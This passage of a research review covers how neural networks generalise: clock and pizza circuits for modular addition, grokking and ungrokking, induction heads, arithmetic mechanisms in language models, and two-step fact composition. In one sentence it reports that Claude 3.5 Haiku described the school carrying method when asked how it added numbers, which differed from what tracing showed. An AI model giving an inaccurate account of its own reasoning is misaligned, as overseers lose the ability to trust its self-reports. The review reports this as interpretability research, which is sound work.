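1. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The coordinates of this point are the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. It adds the angles of a and b. With w = 2πk/p, the identities are cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
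3. It compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)).

The network then adds the results for all its frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The second step requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention. An attention head takes a share of its information from each number, and here that share varies with the angles of a and b. Multiplying the share by the coordinates produces terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

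For example, let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are a seventh of a turn apart. The angles of 3 and 5 add up to eight sevenths of a turn, the same position as one seventh of a turn, which is the angle of 1. The table gives the scores.

| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
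| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 1, leads its neighbours, 0 and 2, by only 0.38. Frequency 2 puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so 0 and 2 are no longer next to 1 and their scores drop. Adding the scores from both frequencies increases the lead to 1.60. This happens because the right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another.

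This matters much more when p is 113. At any single frequency, two wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

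The method works on new pairs because the identities hold for all angles. The network can handle 3 and 5 without having seen them together, as long as it has learned where each number belongs on the circles. It can learn this from other pairs, since each number appeared in the training set about 34 times in first place and about 34 times in second place. A lookup table would have no entry for a new pair. The circuit is still limited to numbers that appeared in training, because any other number would have no learned position.

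### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues first found the circles in the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the vectors that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Of the 512 units in the layer after attention, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

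Patterns like these could exist without affecting the answers, so the ablations are stronger evidence. Ten directions in the 512 activations carry the sine and cosine of the combined angle at each of the five frequencies. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing all but the five frequencies from the output scores lowered the original loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The loss was about 0.0000002 before these changes, so the improvements only slightly raised the probability of correct answers.

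Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. In all four, removing the main frequencies made performance worse than guessing, and removing the other frequencies improved it.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They called the procedure described above the "clock". When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the network could no longer use attention to multiply, and they found another procedure, which they called the "pizza".

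A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but then it averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the sum of the two original angles. All pairs with the same sum fall on the same line, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and so doubles the angle. The score at each frequency is

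|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is the method's weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

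Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify pizza networks. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on pairs separated by particular distances. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. As they let attention vary more freely, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only when attention had more freedom.

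Zhong and colleagues also found networks that arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves. By their strict criterion, only 34% of one-layer transformers had circular representations, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The circular layout therefore seems to depend on the architecture, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

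### Looking for one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

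In a network, each frequency acts as one such clue. A unit becomes active for a group of answers close together on its frequency's circle, and combining units with different frequencies leaves only the right answer. The groups have fuzzy edges, unlike those in the theorem, so the method works even when p is prime. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of random frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, when p is 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its maximum score. When p is a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew logarithmically, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers. Those used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

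Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the pure clock does not arise in practice. They examined one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and found that the inputs to its first layer of units after attention formed the same filled disc as in a pizza network. Zhong and colleagues had based much of their distinction on the final scores, so the two kinds of network might share this stage and still differ later. Both groups agree that the networks combine circles at several frequencies, but they disagree about how the networks add the angles.

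He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how unreliable units can produce a reliable answer. In their two-layer networks, each unit responds to a single frequency and has its own starting angle, or phase. Its output is a noisy vote for the right answer. The phases are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds the votes. To make the mathematics tractable, they analysed units that square their input. What survives the cancellation at each frequency is proportional to

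½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c))

The last two terms are errors that favour 2a and 2b. In the example with p = 7 and all three frequencies, the network still gives the right answer, which scores 1.25. The wrong answers 6 and 3 score 0.38 each, and the rest score −0.5.

### Multiplication, permutations and images

The circles also appear in networks that multiply modulo p, but only if researchers arrange the numbers differently. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that such a network multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Placing the numbers on a circle in order of their exponents makes the circuit look simple. Earlier researchers kept the numbers in their ordinary order, found a mixture of all frequencies and concluded that the network used a less interpretable method.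 A circuit can therefore look complicated because the analyst described it the wrong way.

Researchers can also apply an analysis too broadly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' approach to other mathematical operations, including combining permutations, to test whether different networks learn the same solutions. McCracken and colleagues report that later researchers trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different procedure, which sorts the permutations into groups.

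Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found similar circuits in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs from training, and whenever they held out a pair, they also held out its reverse.

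With one fixed picture per letter, the model first memorised the training pairs and later drew the right letter for nearly all the pairs it had not seen. Its attention layer represented the two inputs with sines and cosines at four main frequencies, and the next layer contained the products of these needed for the addition identities. With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the model seemed to do the arithmetic in the early, noisy steps and refine the drawing afterwards. It could correct a wrong letter that Kim and colleagues inserted early in the process, but not one inserted after a certain step. The point at which the activations stopped being concentrated on a few frequencies predicted that step fairly well (R² = 0.84). Kim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms operate outside modular addition.

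### An explanation of the trained network

A circuit analysis explains more about a particular network than a bound on its average error does. It explains why the network should be right on a pair it was not trained on, and it can help predict where mistakes are likely, such as on numbers opposite each other on a circle in a pizza network with too few circles.

Describing the circuit does not explain why training produced it. Nanda and colleagues' network fitted all its training pairs thousands of steps before it generalised, and at that stage it did not yet rely on the five frequencies. The architecture and training data therefore allowed at least two solutions, one that memorised the pairs and one that added angles.

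## Why does training replace memorisation with a general method?

A network that has memorised its training data already has an almost perfect training loss, so it is not obvious why further training should change how it works. In grokking, memorisation and generalisation happen at different times in the same training run, so researchers can save copies of the network along the way and examine how it changes between the two.

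### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 steps. The change looks sudden if you look only at the networks' outputs. To find out what happened before it, the researchers used the finished circuit's five frequencies to define two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it develops.

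Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's output scores, so it is low if the general circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network can still answer those pairs from memory.

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
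| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, accuracy on both training and test pairs hardly changes, but the network comes to rely less on memory and more on the general circuit. The sum of its squared weights falls during this phase and drops sharply during cleanup, when the network loses its memorised solution.

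Test accuracy can stay low even when the general circuit works, because the memorised solution interferes with it. Suppose the general circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer for every pair. The memorised solution adds 8 to the right answer for a training pair, but for a new pair it adds 8 to some wrong answer. The network then gets the new pair wrong, by 8 to 5. Once the memorised contribution falls below 5, the network gets the pair right.

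According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures of this kind from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. This limits their practical use. Nanda and colleagues, for example, could not use theirs to predict when a network would start to generalise.

The two solutions also share parts of the network. Yang compared copies of two-layer transformers from just before and just after they generalised. In all 12 runs, the representations of the input numbers, the attention layers and the layers of units after attention all contributed more to correct answers on new pairs in the later copies. Yang also found that attention already contributed more than the layers of units to the answers on training pairs when the networks first memorised them. This counts against another group's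 proposal that those layers memorise the data and attention later takes over. Training therefore seems to change what existing parts represent rather than switch from one part to another.

### The cost of memorising

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training replaces memorisation with a general method because the general method can produce the same scores with smaller weights. Even when every training answer is right, the loss keeps falling as the right answer's lead over the others grows. Larger weights increase this lead, but weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. A network with two circuits that both fit the training data can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient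 one and weakening the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorised solution needs more resources as the dataset grows because it has to store each new example, while the general circuit needs no more because it already gets new examples right.

Suppose the general circuit needs weights whose squares add up to 600 to give right answers a certain lead over wrong ones, and memorisation needs 0.5 per training example for the same lead. With 600 examples, memorisation needs a total of 300, so weight decay penalises it less than the general circuit. With 3,000 examples it needs 1,500, and the general circuit has the smaller penalty. The totals are equal at 1,200 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so it doesn't change the critical size.

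This explains which solution the network should end up with. For the network to memorise first, the general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which fixed lookup tables represented the two circuits. One table gave the right answer for every input, while the other gave right answers for the training inputs and confident wrong answers for the rest. Training could change only the strength of each table, which was the product of two adjustable numbers, u and v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, so a table's strength grows slowly if v starts small.

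They started v at 0.005 for the general table and at 1 for the memorising table, and set the memorising table to need weights twice as large. The general table became noticeable only at around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising table. When the general table needed the larger weights instead, test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, test loss fell without delay.

### Taking data away from a trained network

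Varma and colleagues tested the account on small transformers adding modulo 113. They compared how large the weights had to be to produce a given score by memorising and by using the general circuit. For memorising, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. For the general circuit, they trained networks on large samples of true sums and checked that nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric method. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same score when the dataset was larger, and the generalising networks did not. The weight size needed also varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the generalising ones.

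The account also predicts that a network can lose its general method. The researchers took networks trained on all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed at 100%. They called this ungrokking. The threshold was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The researchers only removed examples, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on something new. The results were similar for most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

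Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy, long after they had fitted the training data. This is weaker evidence, because the theory also allowed a network to end up with only one circuit.

The critical size is also less definite than the theory implies. Networks that started with the general method kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. The solution a network uses therefore depends on its training history as well as on the efficiency of each solution.

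If this account applied to all networks, it would help explain Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment. With true labels and enough data, a general solution would be more efficient than memorisation, whereas random labels have no general solution. But Zhang and colleagues' image networks also generalised without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself have an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also expect ordinary tasks to involve many circuits that vary in efficiency and learning speed, so one solution would not replace another all at once.

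### Description length during grokking

The size of the weights is only a rough guide to how much information they hold, because a small weight can still store detail in its later digits. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore measured description length directly. For each saved copy of a network, they rounded the weights and replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations. They searched for the version that compressed to the smallest file while keeping the training loss within a chosen tolerance of the original's.

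When transformers were trained with regularisation on four kinds of modular arithmetic, their description length rose as they memorised the data and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the data, generally stayed complex and never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. Of the cruder methods, compressing the weights without simplifying them gave almost constant file sizes, and rounding alone missed the pattern in networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction.

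Even the simplest networks had vacuous bounds. In the addition task, the training set was a fifth of the 12,769 pairs. The Occam bound gives a useful guarantee for a network that fits every training pair only if the network's description is shorter than about 7,200 bits, or 0.9 kilobytes.

DeMoss and colleagues propose that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. Their measurements show the two happening together, but regularisation could cause both. They designed a penalty that adds noise to the weights during training and favours simpler weight matrices. Networks trained with it grokked and were the most compressible, but they were also trained with weight decay, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

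### Do the weights have to shrink?

Some experiments link grokking closely to the size of the weights. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five models of the same width began to generalise at similar typical weight sizes, averaging 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.003. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports a more direct test, which held the overall size of the weights fixed during training. In some settings, this size controlled how long the network took to generalise. The effect was weaker or absent in networks with normalisation, which rescales activations and so makes the size of the weights matter less.

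However, networks can also generalise late while their weights grow. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for modular arithmetic without weight decay, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results from two other groups. Shrinking weights cannot be the cause of generalisation in these cases.

*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) separated the size of the weights from what the network learns. It added a training term that encouraged representations matching the true structure of the task. At its best, this made a network generalise 2.75 times sooner, even though its weights became two to three times as large. When ordinary networks were trained with the overall size of their weights forced to follow the same course, none of the 15 runs generalised. A term that encouraged a shuffled structure also failed in all 20 runs.

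These results fit an explanation in which a network generalises because its features change. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, distinguish two ways a network can learn. In lazy training, it fits the data by recombining the features it started with, much as a linear model would. In rich training, the features themselves change. A network whose starting features suit the task badly can fit the training data lazily without generalising, then generalise later as its features change. They add that this delay requires a dataset large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

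One can test this explanation by preventing the lazy phase. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) lists several ways to do so, such as starting with smaller weights or making the target outputs larger, and reports that they remove the delay in various settings. It concludes that grokking is a special case of bad starting conditions. That would explain the delay, but not why the features a network eventually learns work on new inputs.

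The two explanations are compatible, since a network has to change its features to build a general circuit, but they differ on what drives the change. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines them by analysing training as a fast fit in the lazy regime, followed by a slow drift among weight settings that all fit the training data. On this view, weight decay can start or speed up the change in features.

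### Memorisation speed and model size

If grokking is a race between a memorising solution and a general one, the size of the network should affect which it learns first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how quickly small transformers memorise and generalise, using division modulo a prime as the task to be generalised. They defined generalisation time as the number of passes through the training data needed to reach 99% accuracy on held-out pairs, and memorisation time as the number needed to fit 99% of an equally large set of random labels.

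Some networks with more than enough capacity to store the whole training set showed no grokking. They generalised without delay because they learned the general method before they could memorise the data.

Larger networks memorise faster. Song and Ye found that memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of a network's capacity that the labels would fill, and was approximately

12.07 × exp(11.1f)

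Memorisation takes about 3,100 passes when the labels would fill half of the network's capacity, and about 37 in a network five times as large, where they would fill a tenth. Generalisation time also falls with size, but less steeply, so networks above a certain size memorise first.

Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which all ten training runs showed a delay. The second size was typically about 32% smaller than the first, which served as the prediction. Song and Ye then fitted formulas to both times and extrapolated to larger primes, which also mean larger datasets. The formulas predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found consistent grokking in five cases above this limit, with primes up to 191, but in none of the networks they tried with primes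 of 193, 197 and 199.

The results are less clear for networks that differ in depth or starting weights, because the researchers could measure both quantities in only a few cases. Memorisation may also have affected their measure of generalisation time, since a network can memorise and generalise in the same run.

The framework predicts when there will be a delay, but it does not explain why a network that has memorised the data then switches to the general method. It also shows that networks can generalise without replacing a memorised solution, since the smaller networks that learned the task found the general method first.

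### How reliably do networks grok?

Researchers have often drawn conclusions about grokking from a few training runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 parameters hundreds of times and counted a run as successful if its held-out accuracy reached 70%. The gap between training and held-out accuracy was small in this network, so the results are better evidence about whether it generalises than about long delays before it does.

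On addition modulo 10, two of ten runs generalised without weight decay. With weight decay of 0.1, nine of ten did, but at 1.0 none did, because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn. A moderate amount of weight decay therefore made generalisation more likely, but it was not necessary.

The amount of training data also mattered. On a harder task, computing ab + cd modulo 10, no run succeeded when the training set covered 10% of the possible inputs. Three of five runs succeeded at 20%, and all five at 40%. A network that seems unable to learn a task may therefore only need more examples.

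Even rounding errors could decide the outcome. Ootani trained the same 300 networks twice, with identical data and starting weights, using one processor thread and then four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. The outcome changed for 49 of the 300 networks, yet the total number of successes was similar, at 74 and 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 networks, again with almost no effect on the total.

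In earlier single runs, the number of threads seemed to affect grokking strongly, but the effect disappeared in these paired comparisons. It is unclear whether larger networks are equally sensitive. But near the threshold for generalisation, a difference between a few runs is weak evidence for any explanation.

### Does simplification cause generalisation?

In modular addition, removing the memorised solution causes the sudden rise in test accuracy, but only by exposing a general method that was already forming. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss supports this, because deleting everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss of copies of the network saved before its test loss began to fall.

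The pressure to keep weights small also affects which method a network uses. The best evidence is ungrokking: when the amount of data is reduced, memorising it takes smaller weights, and the general method disappears. But this pressure is not the only cause, because some networks generalise without weight decay while their weights grow. Those networks might still become simpler, in the sense of having a shorter description, but DeMoss and colleagues could not test this because none of their networks generalised without regularisation. The most plausible conclusion is that weight decay helps a general method displace memorisation, but that the network must first learn suitable features, which small weights alone do not provide.

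Simplification can also come after generalisation. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, to find the shortest distances in graphs such as road maps. They trained it on graphs with at most six points, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and tested it on graphs with up to 200. The network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the data, almost as soon as it had fitted the training graphs.

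The smallest working circuit found at that stage had 73 connections. It shrank to 31 after 2,000 passes and to 10 by 3,000, the theoretical minimum for the method, while its test loss barely changed, from 0.058 to 0.055. In a variant of the task, the final circuit did not work by itself until about 18,000 passes. The earlier circuits needed the removed connections to find the right distances, so these connections were not left over from memorisation. Here the penalty made a general method more compact long after the network had learned it.

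## Do circuits explain how large language models generalise?

In the modular addition experiments, researchers knew which task the network had learned. A large language model learns from many kinds of text, so researchers have to choose a behaviour and search for the parts of the model that produce it. One of the first circuits they found was the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern that appears only in its current prompt.

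### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the tokens "A B" and, some way further on, another "A". An induction head makes the model predict B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. The position of B now also records that A came before it.
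2. At the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, searches the earlier positions for one that records a preceding A. It finds B.
3. The induction head copies B to the output, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

These steps work for any A and B, so the model doesn't need a stored list of word pairs. After an invented surname has appeared once, the model can complete it when the first syllable appears again. Olsson and colleagues point out that the circuit can work even on out-of-distribution text, as long as patterns from early in the text continue later. When they don't, the circuit causes errors. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter", and models got worse at predicting "Potter" while their induction heads were forming.

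### Does it account for learning from context?

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in predictions from earlier text, as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, and about 0.4 nats after 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another head's output, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

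The researchers then changed the architecture so that a head could search for a position by its previous token as well as its own, a job otherwise done by the earlier head. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and larger models showed it sooner. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the researchers had no removal experiments and relied mainly on the timing, sometimes with only 15 saved copies per training run. They acknowledge that another new ability, such as combining information across layers, might have produced both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning.

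Later experiments that removed induction heads support a causal role for them, but the size of the effect varies. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences after their induction heads were removed. The performance of a 3-billion-parameter model dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing only the strongest induction head had a significant effect in three small models but a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other heads could take over.

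Copying also differs from learning a task from examples. If a prompt gives several English words with their French translations, the model cannot copy the translation of the next word because the prompt does not contain it. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. Removing the function-vector heads harmed learning from examples more than removing the induction heads did, especially in larger models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for three further models. It also reports that induction heads became more important for predicting tokens later in a long text, and in two of the models they eventually mattered more there than function-vector heads did. The loss difference that Olsson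 and colleagues used therefore makes induction heads look more important than a test with worked examples would.

Training also changes the model before and after the sudden jump. The small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) first learned a partial solution, choosing randomly between the two labels in the prompt instead of among all five possible labels. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed their role during training.

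*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point at which induction heads form can be predicted fairly well from the batch size and the length of the training texts, and does not depend on the size of the model. Whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in a text and how reliably the second token follows the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of another small transformer to 19 quantities, of which only three grew large. Those three make up the induction head, and a model in which only they could change learned in nearly the same way.

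### Arithmetic: an algorithm or a collection of rules?

Arithmetic is a useful test case because a model could get right answers from a general procedure or from many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which individual units respond to simple patterns and raise the probability of answers that fit them. One unit, for example, responds when the answer lies between 4 and 6, and most strongly promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05. For 36 + 59, one unit might promote answers between 90 and 100 and another answers that end in 5. Each promotes many wrong answers, but 95 is the only number that both promote.

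In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported a more orderly mechanism in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represented each number by its size and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Editing these representations changed the models' answers, which suggests that the models use them. The researchers concluded that the models add numbers by combining angles, as in the "clock" procedure for modular addition, but they could not determine exactly how the units do this.

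As in modular addition, the circles complement one another. The one with period 100 gives the approximate size of the sum, and those with shorter periods determine its last digit.

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The last-digit path works like a memorised table. Such a table needs only 100 entries, one for each possible pair of digits, so it also covers sums that were not in the training data. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is not what the tracing showed.

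All three studies found that models combine approximate size with more exact information about the digits, and none found the column-by-column method taught in school. Their descriptions also overlap, because "ends in 5" is a position on the circle with period 10, and "between 90 and 100" is a rough position on the circle with period 100. A unit that looks like a separate heuristic may therefore be one of the fuzzy clues that McCracken and colleagues described in modular addition.

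The studies disagree on whether these parts form a single algorithm. The answer affects how well a model should handle new sums, because separate rules may not cover some of them, while a formula for angles covers every pair of numbers represented on the circles. More recent evidence suggests that different tasks share much of the same mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 mechanism for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

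But the sharing is incomplete. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote addition problems in several ways and looked for a circuit for each version in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. For three of five pairs of versions, each circuit also explained the model's behaviour on the other version. For the remaining two pairs, only one of the two circuits did.

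### Memorised errors as exceptions to a general method

Zhang and colleagues' image networks could memorise corrupted labels and still learn from the correct ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) examined how small transformers do this. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and an eight-layer model on 6,400 questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require two facts. In both training sets, 5% of the answers were wrong. Both models learned to reproduce almost all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still answered almost all new questions correctly.

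The addition model learned the general method before it memorised the wrong answers, the reverse of the order in grokking. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for almost all the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give the memorised answers instead.

The network still computed many of the correct answers before replacing them with memorised ones. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. At layer 2, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%. In the two-fact task, memorisation relied partly on the general method. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the activations, the memorised answers also became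 less likely, even though a model could in principle memorise a wrong answer without working out who Adam's mentor is.

The addition model memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct answer is 7564. The unit that mattered most for this error normally responds strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Memorisation reduced its activation for this problem from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its overall activation pattern largely intact. The network can therefore store a few wrong labels as small exceptions to a computation it keeps using, which helps explain why they do little harm. Du and colleagues tested at most 10% wrong labels and expect generalisation to collapse as that share grows.

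### New facts that a general circuit cannot use

A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. Standard transformers often fail at this when they have to answer without writing out the steps. One explanation is that they look up facts in early layers, so by the time they have identified Michelle, the computation has already passed the layers that hold her year of birth.

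He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* by using a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. It learned 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, and 2,000 of those facts never appeared in its two-step training questions. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps. It took another 200,000 to consistently identify the middle entity in two-step questions about the withheld facts, and it answered those questions reliably only after a million steps.

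When He and colleagues added training questions that paired each withheld fact with an ordinary one, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. They conclude that the circuit had formed early, and that the long delay came from connecting the withheld facts to it.

They then fine-tuned the network on 2,000 new facts. It could use a new fact immediately in the first step of a question. If the new fact belonged in the second step, the network identified the right middle entity but still failed to answer. So even a circuit that generalised well to withheld combinations of old facts could use new facts only in the first step.

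In another version, the added questions used the withheld facts only in the second step. This network showed the same late rise in accuracy, but it did not identify the middle entity as an intermediate step and could not combine new facts with old ones. Delayed generalisation on a test set therefore does not prove that a network has formed the expected circuit.

Pretrained language models also struggle to combine facts they learn through fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 biomedical or academic facts. The models recalled 97 to 100% of the facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in embryos.

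Dai and colleagues suspected the facts were in layers where the models' reasoning circuits could not use them. They copied the representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another, and accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper limits, because they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 36 layers has 1,296 pairs. Inserting the representation of an unrelated entity helped much less, but they tried that control only once per layer.

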